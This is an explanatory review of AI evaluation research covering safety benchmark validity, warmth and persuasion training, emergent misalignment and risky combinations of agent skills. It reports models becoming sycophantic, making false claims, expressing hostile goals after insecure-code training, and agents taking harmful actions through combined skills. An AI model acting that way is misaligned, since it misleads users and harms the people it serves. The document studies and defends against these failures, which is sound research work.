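If a safety benchmark measures something other than capability, other benchmarks for the same safety concept should rank models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this on 53 models from 31 families, using 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks.

They adapted two ideas that social scientists use to check a test. Convergent validity means that tests of the same concept give similar results, and discriminant validity means that tests of different concepts give less similar ones. For instance, two bathroom scales should rank a group of people in nearly the same order. A scale and a tape measure should agree less, because weight and height are related but different.

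AI has no benchmark that everyone accepts as the standard, so Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by concept, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, based mainly on what each benchmark's makers claimed to measure. They then compared the rankings within and between these groups.

Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks that use multi-turn conversations or need human graders, to limit cost and allow automatic scoring. Their results therefore may not apply to tests in which a patient argues back or a nurse judges the answer. Their sample also lacks the flagship models of 2026.

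The main analysis excluded eight of the 56 benchmarks. Four barely separated the best models from the middling ones. In the other four, scores depended too much on the format of the answer. One of these was bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories. Models were told to answer in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

Capability benchmarks labeled as measuring the same concept agreed well with one another. Safety benchmarks agreed less, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. A developer could therefore look good or bad on "bias" depending on which benchmark it chose.

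The tests may still be sound, because bias covers many things. A model that avoids stereotypes in stories may still recommend different loans for different groups. But if bias has several independent parts, a single score can't represent them all.

Capability concepts had the opposite problem, in that reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with other reasoning benchmarks. Excluding summarisation, which did separate from the rest, Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same concept correlated, on average, about as strongly as benchmarks for different concepts. A developer that reports separate scores for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension may be reporting nearly the same ranking three times.

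### The test at the level of single answers

Two models can get the same benchmark average by answering different questions correctly, so Desai and colleagues repeated the comparison using individual answers from 37 benchmarks. They used a simple version of the exam formula, P = σ(θ − b), where P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty.

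For every pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, once giving each model a single θ for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate θ for each. They hid 20% of the answers during fitting and checked how well each version predicted them. If one θ predicts the hidden answers as well as two, there is little evidence that the two benchmarks measure different abilities.

AUC measures how well the formula predicts which answers are correct. It is the probability that the formula rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Among benchmarks that measure the same concept, adding a second θ improved AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, it improved AUC by only 0.011. These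 results agree with the rankings, though all the gains are small.

The largest gain, 0.062, came from pairing refusal with over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, with an average correlation of −0.42. Desai and colleagues see this as a sign that the two kinds of test measure different concepts, as their designers intended. But the version with a single θ can't represent an inverse relation, which probably explains part of the gain. Refusal and over-refusal could be two ends of one propensity, caution, which is useful only in moderation. Either way, it makes sense to report the two scores together, because a developer can raise the refusal score by making the model refuse almost everything.

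### A bias benchmark that behaves like a reasoning test

BBQ is a set of questions about people from different social groups. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "not answerable". A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at reasoning.

Desai and colleagues compared how strongly BBQ accuracy correlated with reasoning benchmarks and with other bias benchmarks, ignoring the sign of the correlations. The average correlation with reasoning was higher by 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. They also tested a benchmark in which models predict a person's income from traits such as age, race and education. It was more closely related to knowledge than to bias, and models with more knowledge tended to get worse fairness scores, possibly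 because that knowledge includes more information about how income differs between groups.

The BBQ result needs some care because Desai and colleagues averaged the benchmark's two halves, one with ambiguous passages and one with passages that supply the answer. Ren and colleagues had found that scores on the half with answers correlated with capability at 76.8%, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous half. BBQ's makers included the questions with answers as a comparison, and Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting them as a safety result. Averaging the halves may weaken a useful test of bias by mixing in a test of reading comprehension.

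Companies rely on the average. Desai and colleagues looked at 11 recent model releases and found that three reported BBQ accuracy. It was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A better score for the next model may show that it reads more carefully, but the clinic wants to know whether it gives different advice to patients from different groups.

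Tests can also rank models similarly because they share a scoring format. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more similarly to other multiple-choice tests than to refusal tests with free-form answers. Desai and colleagues also predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from their formats and concepts, and format was the better predictor (a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for concept). But format and concept are hard to separate in these data. The only benchmarks in the main analysis graded by a language model were tests of refusal and over-refusal, so grouping benchmarks by grader is nearly the same as grouping them by concept.

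A safeguard can also change a capability score. The study counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Its low score is therefore a poor measure of its hazardous knowledge.

### One capability factor or several

The method in *Safetywashing* assumes that one number can represent general capability. Statisticians call such a number a general capability factor if it accounts for most of the differences between models. The strongest recent support for this assumption comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and a comparison with random data gave no reason to add a second.

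Percentages like these are largely another way of stating the average correlation. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for this share of the variance:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For the 12 benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, which have an average correlation of 0.675, the formula gives 70.2%, close to the actual 70.8%. The share also depends on which benchmarks researchers include. Ten exams with similar demands will produce a strong factor, and adding tests of flattery or refusal will weaken it.

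Haznitrama and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks miss some abilities. They adapted three psychological tests for language models and gave them to ten models. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, which fits a general factor. But scores on one of the tests, a set of visual puzzles, barely correlated with the benchmark average (0.09). With so few models, this is only a hint of a separate visual ability.

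The factor may also be getting weaker. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) divided models by release date and analysed four benchmarks in each period. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer links the drop to reasoning models, which improved more on some tasks than on others.

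However, the last period contains only four models, and Krakauer calls the finding unconfirmed. A simpler explanation is that correlations fall once most new models score close to 100% on an old benchmark, because the remaining differences are small and partly random. This happens even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

Desai and colleagues found no such weakening. Capability concepts were no easier to tell apart among the 26 models released from October 2024 onwards than among the 27 older ones. A single factor still seems to be a good summary of how models differ on standard text-based capability tests, but it is a poor summary of their propensities.

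Even a strong general factor may not correspond to a single capacity inside a model. Krakauer recalls a long dispute about human intelligence, in which some psychologists thought the general factor was a real mental capacity and others thought it was a statistical summary of many overlapping skills. He adds that models, unlike people taking an exam, aren't independent, because developers train them on overlapping data and build each one to improve on the last. Later models therefore do better than early ones at everything, which produces correlations between almost any two skills.

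### Testing the explanation

A high correlation between capability and safety scores is compatible with several explanations. The safety benchmark may actually measure capability, or greater capability may make models safer. Richer developers may also train larger models and spend more on safety training, which would make both scores rise together across the industry even if neither affects the other.

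Partial correlation is one way to narrow this down. It estimates how two scores X and Y are related among models with the same value of a third variable, Z:

r(XY | Z) = (r_XY − r_XZ · r_YZ) / √((1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²)).

Two truthfulness tests might correlate at 0.7 with each other and each at 0.8 with general capability. Holding capability constant reduces the correlation between the tests to (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17, so most of their agreement came from general capability.

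Correcting for capability can also reveal agreement between benchmarks. If two honesty tests are uncorrelated with each other, but one correlates with capability at 0.6 and the other at −0.6, their partial correlation controlling for capability is 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56. This could explain some of the weak agreement between safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor from their comparisons and suggest that future work should.

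Partial correlation can control only for variables that researchers have measured, and developers rarely publish how much safety training a model received. If the capability score is noisy, some of the influence of capability remains in the result. And if capability does make models more truthful, holding it constant removes a real effect.

Comparing models within a family helps separate the effect of capability from differences between developers. Suppose one developer makes three weak models that refuse 40%, 35% and 30% of harmful requests, from the least to the most capable. Another makes three stronger models that refuse 80%, 75% and 70%. Within each family, refusal falls as capability rises, so the rank correlation is −1. Across all six models, however, the correlation is 0.54, because the developer with the more capable models also trained them more strictly.

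The sample of 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* would allow a small check of whether differences between developers explain why a benchmark tracks capability. Eight of the models belong to one family, Qwen1.5, and range from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. Their capability scores cover about four fifths of the full sample's range. If a benchmark tracked capability as well among these eight as among all 26, differences between developers would be a less likely explanation. However, eight models is a small sample, and a developer may also train its small and large models differently.

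Desai and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families of models instead of single models, because closely related models provide less independent evidence. This makes the margins more realistic, but the correlations themselves still mix differences within families with differences between them.

Even if all these checks confirm that truthfulness improves because of capability, the improvement may still be real. A patient who gets fewer false answers is better off, whether the cause is safety research or a larger model. Ren and colleagues concede that a property may well improve with capability if the benchmark measures it properly. They conclude that safety researchers should then work on problems that larger models won't solve. The charge of safetywashing is therefore about who deserves credit for a gain and where effort should go next.

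A real gain in one property also doesn't make a model safer overall, since the same increase in ability brings more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A developer could make its claim clearer by comparing the model's safety score with the score predicted from its capability. If models of similar ability score about 70% on truthfulness and the new one scores 78%, the extra eight points are better evidence of safety work than the 78% alone. They could still come from chance or from practice with the test. Training the same model in different ways and measuring both capability and truthfulness would give a firmer answer.

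## Training a model for one trait and measuring the others

A correlation between traits across models can have several explanations. An experimenter can rule out most of them by making two copies of one model, training one copy to have more of some trait, and giving both the same tests. The copies started with the same size, knowledge and safety training, so none of these can explain a difference in their results.

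The training itself might explain any difference between the two copies, though. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can make the model worse at things it used to do well, whatever the new data are meant to teach. The second copy therefore needs training too, on data that match the first copy's in everything except the trait. Medical researchers give a comparison group a placebo for much the same reason.

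Suppose a model gets 20% of medical questions wrong. After training on warmly worded replies, one copy gets 30% wrong. Another copy, trained on the same replies in their ordinary wording, gets 23% wrong. Training on those conversations explains 3 of the 10 extra points, and the warm wording explains the other 7:

effect of the trait = (trained copy − original) − (control copy − original).

The original model's score cancels out, so the effect is the difference between the two trained copies' scores. The two sets of training replies also have to match closely in everything except warmth. If the warm replies were also shorter, the 7-point difference would be the combined effect of warmth and brevity.

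### Warmth and accuracy

The rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points cited in the *International AI Safety Report* comes from an experiment of this type. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound like the user's closest friend. They instructed GPT-4o to keep every fact and checked a sample of 50 rewrites. They then compared each original model with a version trained on two passes through the rewritten conversations.

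The warm models made more errors on all four main tests.

| Test | What it asks | Average rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | Prompts that invite the model to promote a conspiracy theory | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

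The later version in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), reports a rise of 5.4 points for disinformation and the same figures for the rest. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, and warmth training raised them by 7.4 points on average. The summaries of both versions give a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of these averages. The average gap between the warm and original models exceeds 10 points only when the user also expresses sadness or a false belief.

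Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the same questions. The gap between warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, and shrank to 5.2 when the user looked up to the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference. When the user stated a wrong answer (such as London for the capital of France), the gap was 11 points. It was 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion, compared with 6.8 for plain questions in the same analysis. On the additive scale, that difference is an interaction of 5.3 points between warm training and what the user says. The patient is close to the worst case because she thinks her chest discomfort is indigestion and is probably worried.

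The change mostly did not show up on standard tests. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on a set of school mathematics problems, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

The researchers also checked other explanations for the errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. For a more important check, the researchers trained "cold" versions of the Qwen model and the larger Llama model on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. The published version added a cold GPT-4o. The cold models' errors rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13. These models did better than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was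 statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

So fine-tuning on these conversations did not always cause errors. But a terse style may itself help a model answer factual questions, in which case the difference between the warm and cold models would combine the harm from warmth with a benefit from coldness. The two versions of GPT-4o are also less comparable, because the researchers trained the cold one at a lower learning rate, which makes smaller changes to the model.

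### The reply: was it warmth or fine-tuning?

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, October 2026) added a control that used the original replies, in their ordinary tone. The researchers rebuilt the training data with more conversations (15,870) and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the ordinary or the warm version. The table shows the change in percentage points from the model before this training, with the ordinary tone first and the warm tone second. A minus sign means a worse score.

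| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| MASK (honesty) | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

Training on ordinary replies lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points across the three accuracy tests and three models. Training on warm replies lowered them by 5.9 points, so on these figures warmth did no extra damage. Shi and colleagues attribute the drops to distribution shift, meaning that the training data (long, varied chats) differed from the tests (mostly single factual questions). In a second experiment, they trained on 4,803 examples closer to the tests. Training on warm replies then lowered scores on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA by at most 3 points, even though the training data included neither test.

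This is good evidence that fine-tuning can produce losses that look like an effect of warmth. It is weaker evidence about the original experiment, partly because the new training used about five times as many conversations overall and twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models. Also, if training on ordinary replies had caused a 6-point loss in the earlier study, the cold style would have had to offset about that much for the cold models to do as well as they did. That could have happened, but nobody has shown it. The critique applies best to the small Llama model, since its MMLU score also fell and it had no cold control.

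The tests differ too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues used free-form answers and found that the multiple-choice MMLU mostly failed to detect the problem. The new sycophancy test uses opinion questions about philosophy, politics and language research. The models already sided with the user about 95% of the time before warmth training, so the training could hardly make their scores worse.

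Some of the reply's results suggest that warmth can reduce accuracy and honesty. Shi and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This leaves the model itself unchanged, so fine-tuning can't explain the differences. When the earlier study's warm prompt replaced a short neutral one, Llama's score fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. GPT-4o-mini lost only 1 and 2 points on these tests. It lost 11 on TriviaQA, but that test requires an exact match and may have marked some correct answers wrong because of their chattier wording. But the same prompt raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%. In the second fine-tuning experiment, warm replies also lowered all three models' honesty scores, by 9 to 23 points. For each model, a version that adapted its tone to the subject scored higher on honesty.

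The third method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Shi and colleagues rewarded the model Qwen2.5-7B mainly for empathy. Its empathy score rose from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5, while factual recall and honesty each fell by about 6 points. This was a single run with no control rewarded for something neutral, so it can't show whether empathy or the extra training caused the losses.

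The reply shows that the trade-off is avoidable, but not that it is just a product of the training method. When the system prompt allowed a warm tone but put accuracy first, both GPT-4o-mini and Llama scored higher on empathy, TruthfulQA and MedQA than they did with the neutral prompt.

The evidence now supports a narrower claim than the original headline. Training larger models to be warm made them less accurate than training them to be cold, and users' sadness or false beliefs widened the gap between warm and original models. We won't know how much of this is due to warmth until someone trains the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models on ordinary replies and gives them the same free-answer tests. A company deciding how friendly its assistant should sound needs that answer, while one that has already fine-tuned its assistant mainly needs to know whether it now makes more mistakes, whatever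 the cause.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Wrong answers do more harm when people believe them, so it matters whether warmth also persuades. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this with 407 people, who had to decide whether a fictional city should fund precautions for a flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 argued against the experts. Its tone was either warm or neutral, and for some people it tied its explanations to their work and hobbies. The neutral assistant without personal references was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or personal references made it less persuasive, but adding both restored most of the effect, so testing each one alone would have been misleading about the combination. Warmth in this study meant greetings, praise and emojis, and a subtler kind might be more persuasive.

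Developers can also aim for persuasion directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects accuracy. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the persuasive effect is the difference in ratings from a control group that had no such conversation. A language model with web search graded the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its grades correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

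One method used a reward model, a second model trained to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the most promising. Another method fine-tuned the chatbot on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table shows the results for two Llama models, along with the difference between two versions of GPT-4o.

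| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Instructions had a similar effect. Telling the models to argue with facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. But with that instruction, only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

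The comparison between the two GPT-4o versions shows the effect of OpenAI's update, but OpenAI didn't disclose what it changed, so the loss of accuracy may have nothing to do with persuasion. The reward-model result is easier to interpret because the underlying chatbot stayed the same, though the effect on accuracy is small. The fine-tuning result shows that training on persuasive conversations doesn't have to make a model less accurate.

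Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely reason that models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The changes that made models more persuasive also made them produce more factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A model that makes many claims may run out of accurate ones. The false claims themselves didn't seem to help. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. So the loss of accuracy looks more like a side effect of persuasive methods than something they require.

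The amount of false information can still grow a lot. In the most persuasive combinations, models made 22.1 factual claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, which is roughly 6.6 false claims. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims per conversation and 16.0% were inaccurate, or roughly 0.9 false claims.

Some ways of making a given model more persuasive also make it less accurate, but a comparison across models could have suggested the opposite. Among open models with the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, because size improves both traits. A researcher who only correlated the two scores might conclude that more persuasive models are more truthful, and a developer might expect persuasion training to be harmless.

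The models date from May 2025 or earlier, and the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot. Newer models may well be more accurate in absolute terms, but evaluators would still need to check what persuasion training does to them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Warmth, persuasion and accuracy are all aspects of how a model answers questions, so a link between them isn't surprising. Emergent misalignment is more surprising, because training a model on one narrow, flawed task makes it behave badly in unrelated subjects. Ibrahim and colleagues cite it as related evidence that narrow fine-tuning can change a model in ways its developers didn't intend.

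Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code had a security hole that the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, so the 20% figure is not typical of all conversations. The version in *Nature* (2026) reports rates of up to 50% for some models.

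One control, a copy trained on secure code for similar requests, did not become misaligned, which makes general damage from fine-tuning an unlikely cause. A second control was trained on the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but with requests that said the code was for a computer security class. It did not become misaligned either, so what mattered was apparently the implied intention behind the code. Without the harmless reason, the answers looked like the work of someone who wanted to harm the user, rather than help from a teacher.

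This result led to the persona explanation, according to which training strengthens a kind of character that the model had already learned from its original training data. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside affected models that was associated with morally dubious characters in text. Misaligned answers became more common when they strengthened this pattern and less common when they weakened it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

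The models trained on insecure code still refused many harmful requests, unlike models that researchers had deliberately trained to comply with them. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that fine-tuning had worn away the model's safety training. Fewer refusals also wouldn't explain why a model expresses hostile opinions in response to harmless prompts.

A third account concerns why a model doesn't just learn to write bad code. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn only the narrow habit if training also penalises changes in its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, it tends to become generally misaligned, which they found to be a more stable and efficient solution. This is compatible with the persona explanation and suggests why training might produce a bad character instead of a single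 bad habit.

Something milder may happen when a model is trained for warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften or withhold the truth to protect a relationship, and that models learn this pattern from human conversations. Training a model to sound like a close friend could then also make it reluctant to contradict the user. This is a guess, but it would explain why the models did worse when a sad user stated a false belief.

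### Testing the traits that training did not target

These experiments share an evaluation design. After training a model to change one trait, the developer reruns the tests of its other traits and compares the results with those of the original model and a control model, which had the same training except for the part that targets the trait.

The choice of tests matters more than their number. A developer that made its model warmer and then reran only MMLU and a refusal test would probably have found no problem. The retest should include questions with free-form answers, prompts from upset users, and prompts from users who already believe something false. It should also include some open questions on subjects far from the training data, since nobody is likely to guess that training a model on insecure code would affect what it says about enslaving humanity.

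Detecting small changes requires large samples. If a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points when each version answers its own set of 500 questions. Giving both versions the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference. If those are 10% of the total, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. A developer that runs 40 such tests should still expect about two false alarms at the usual 5% threshold, so it's worth repeating any test that shows a drop. Repeating the training is even better, since two runs on the same data can produce different models.

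Whoever changes a model is responsible for retesting it. A large developer can at least compare the new version with the old one and switch back. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic. If a clinic hires a contractor to train its assistant to sound friendlier, the developer's system card no longer describes the model the clinic uses. To retest the assistant, the contractor would have to keep a copy of the old version and give both versions the same questions from patients.

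## Agent tools that pass review singly and fail in combination

A clinic can also change its assistant by giving it new skills, without retraining the model. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular task, often with scripts and reference files. It extends an agent, a system that uses a language model to take actions such as running commands or sending messages. The agent always sees each skill's name and description but reads the full instructions only when a task requires them. It then follows them with whatever permissions the user has granted. One skill might let the clinic's assistant summarise patients' records, and another might let it send appointment reminders.

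People share agent skills on public hubs. One hub, SkillsMP, indexes more than four million skill files, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026). Attackers use the hubs too, so several hubs, though not SkillsMP, automatically scan submitted skills.

These scanners mostly examine one skill at a time. A hub receives skills individually, without information about what else a user has installed. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) points out that users may collect skills from different authors at different times, so perhaps no one has reviewed the whole set.

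Reviewing a single skill is already difficult. Yang and colleagues found that the best scanner hubs use missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. Many of the false alarms concerned sensitive operations that the skill needed for its legitimate purpose. Scanners also give conflicting results. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined software engineering skills on ClawHub, another hub, and found that two scanners both flagged 19.6% of them as suspicious, and only one flagged a further 28.7%. But even a perfect single-skill scanner would miss a harm that requires two skills.

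### Counting risky pairs

To find out how common such pairs might be, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub. They labelled each skill with the capabilities it seemed to have, from a list of eight that included reading files, using credentials and sending data over a network. They then defined ten forbidden patterns, each a combination of two or three capabilities. A skill that matched a pattern by itself failed the inspection. The 651 skills that passed form 211,575 possible pairs.

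Their main measure is the compositional candidate rate:

candidate rate = (pairs that match a forbidden pattern together) / (pairs in which each skill passes alone).

The result was 47,075 of 211,575 pairs, or 22.25%. Wang and colleagues stress that these pairs are structural candidates, not demonstrated harms. Each has the ingredients for a harm, but the count does not show whether an agent would ever combine them.

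The rate of flagged pairs depends mostly on how common each capability is. One forbidden pattern, reading files and sending data, accounts for 33,708 of the flagged pairs. Any skill that could do both had already failed individual review, so each of these pairs combines a skill that can read files but not send data with one that can send data but not read files. A hub with 159 skills of one kind and 212 of the other would have exactly 33,708 such pairs, even if no agent ever passed data between them.

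The capability labels are also unreliable because software assigned them by searching for telltale words and code. For example, the phrase "no API keys needed" could get a skill labeled as using credentials. So a human reviewer checked 200 matches between a pair and a pattern, 20 for each pattern. After weighting by how common each pattern is, 18.2% of matches were plausible risks (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%). If the matches for a given pair tend to be right or wrong together, about 4% of the 211,575 pairs are plausible risks.

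This estimate depends heavily on a few judgements. The most common pattern accounts for 43% of all matches, and the reviewer upheld only two of its 20 sampled cases. Upholding two more would have raised the overall figure from 18.2% to about 22.5%. The sole reviewer also saw the verdicts of two language models before deciding and never overruled them when they agreed.

Even a 4% rate of risky pairs would matter to someone who installs many skills. Twenty skills form 190 pairs, so twenty chosen at random from those that passed inspection individually would include about eight risky pairs. Real users don't choose at random, so their number could be higher or lower.

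A stricter search found far fewer problems. Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from popular code repositories for evidence that one skill's output could reach another and lead to an action the user hadn't authorised. They found two such combinations and showed that an attacker could exploit both. In the same collection, analysts confirmed 53 weaknesses within single skills. The two studies used different collections, but their results probably differ mainly because a shared pattern of capabilities is much easier to find than a working connection. The scanner may also have missed some connections. It found 99.6% of the risky sets in a benchmark, but nobody knows how many risky sets the public skills contain.

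### What agents did with the combinations

Counting pairs can't show what agents do with them. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, ran agents in simulated environments and counted a harm only when the agent took the harmful action, not when it merely described it. They tested three kinds of dependency. In capability flow, one skill provides information that another acts on. In trust transfer, a favourable review from one skill makes the agent more willing to install another. In authorisation confusion, the agent treats advice as permission.

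The table shows the percentage of trials that ended in harm, first without the combination and then with it. For capability flow, the figure without the combination is for the second skill alone, because the first skill alone never led to harm.

| Model | Capability flow | Trust transfer | Authorisation confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6 → 48.1 | not tested | 2.9 → 17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 → 4.4 | 0 → 96.5 | 9.5 → 7.3 |
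| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7 → 1.3 | 0 → 25.2 | 2.0 → 17.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 → 0 | 0 → 100 | 8.7 → 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3 → 30.0 | 5.5 → 97.8 | 10.0 → 35.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7 → 75.5 | 0 → 100 | 19.4 → 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 → 91.5 | not tested | 26.9 → 43.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3 → 25.5 | not tested | 10.5 → 17.4 |
| GLM-5 | 0.7 → 26.4 | not tested | 20.1 → 52.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | not tested | not tested | 47.3 → 88.4 |
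| Average | 1.4 → 33.6 | 1.1 → 83.9 | 15.7 → 34.0 |

For capability flow, the interaction on the additive scale is about 32 percentage points. But a trial counted as harmful only if one skill found a target and the other acted on that same target, so the rates for single skills had to be close to zero. The combined rates, which range from 0% to 91.5%, are more informative. A model's result on one kind of dependency is also a poor predictor of its results on the others. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never caused harm through capability flow, but in the trust-transfer test it installed the harmful skill in all 401 trials.

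The results for authorisation confusion need a different baseline. Giving the agent ordinary background on the task, without a specified pair of skills, raised risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%, which is the 71.8% rise that Xie and colleagues highlight. Strong advice from another skill brought the rate to 34.0%, only 7 points more. On a subset of 52 cases, the rate was lower with a skill that reported plain findings (18.4%) than with background alone (35.1%).

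Xie and colleagues write the risk of a combination as a product:

r = a × q,

where a is the probability that the agent uses the skills together and q is the probability that harm follows if it does. In the capability-flow test, explicit instructions to use both skills raised the harm rate only from 33.6% to 35.9%, which suggests that a was already high for these tasks. It may be much lower in everyday use, where most tasks don't need both skills.

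To separate the effect of the skills from that of the request, Wang and colleagues gave six models the same openly harmful request and changed only which skills were installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 with an unrelated pair and 11 with a pair that matched a forbidden pattern, so the risky pair did not make them more compliant. This doesn't contradict the capability-flow results, because those tests used ordinary-sounding tasks. But it shows why a test of a combination needs a control that uses other skills or no skills.

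### When an outcome needs two capabilities

There is also a mathematical argument against relying on single checks, in Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Suppose the clinic's assistant can disclose a patient's record to an outsider only if it can both read records and send messages. Write these capabilities as u₁ and u₂, and the forbidden outcome as f. The rule is

{u₁, u₂} → f.

The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A by applying its rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Here, cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so each capability is safe alone. But cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, and f is forbidden, so the two together are unsafe. This example proves the theorem that two safe sets can have an unsafe union.

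A graph of single prerequisites can't represent the rule. In such a graph, an arrow from u₁ to f means that reading records is enough to disclose them, so drawing it makes the reading skill look unsafe by itself. An arrow from u₂ has the same problem. With neither arrow, the graph shows f as out of reach even when both skills are present. Spera therefore uses a hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several capabilities and applies only when all of them are present. An ordinary graph could do the same with an extra node for "reads and sends", but someone would first have to know that this combination matters.

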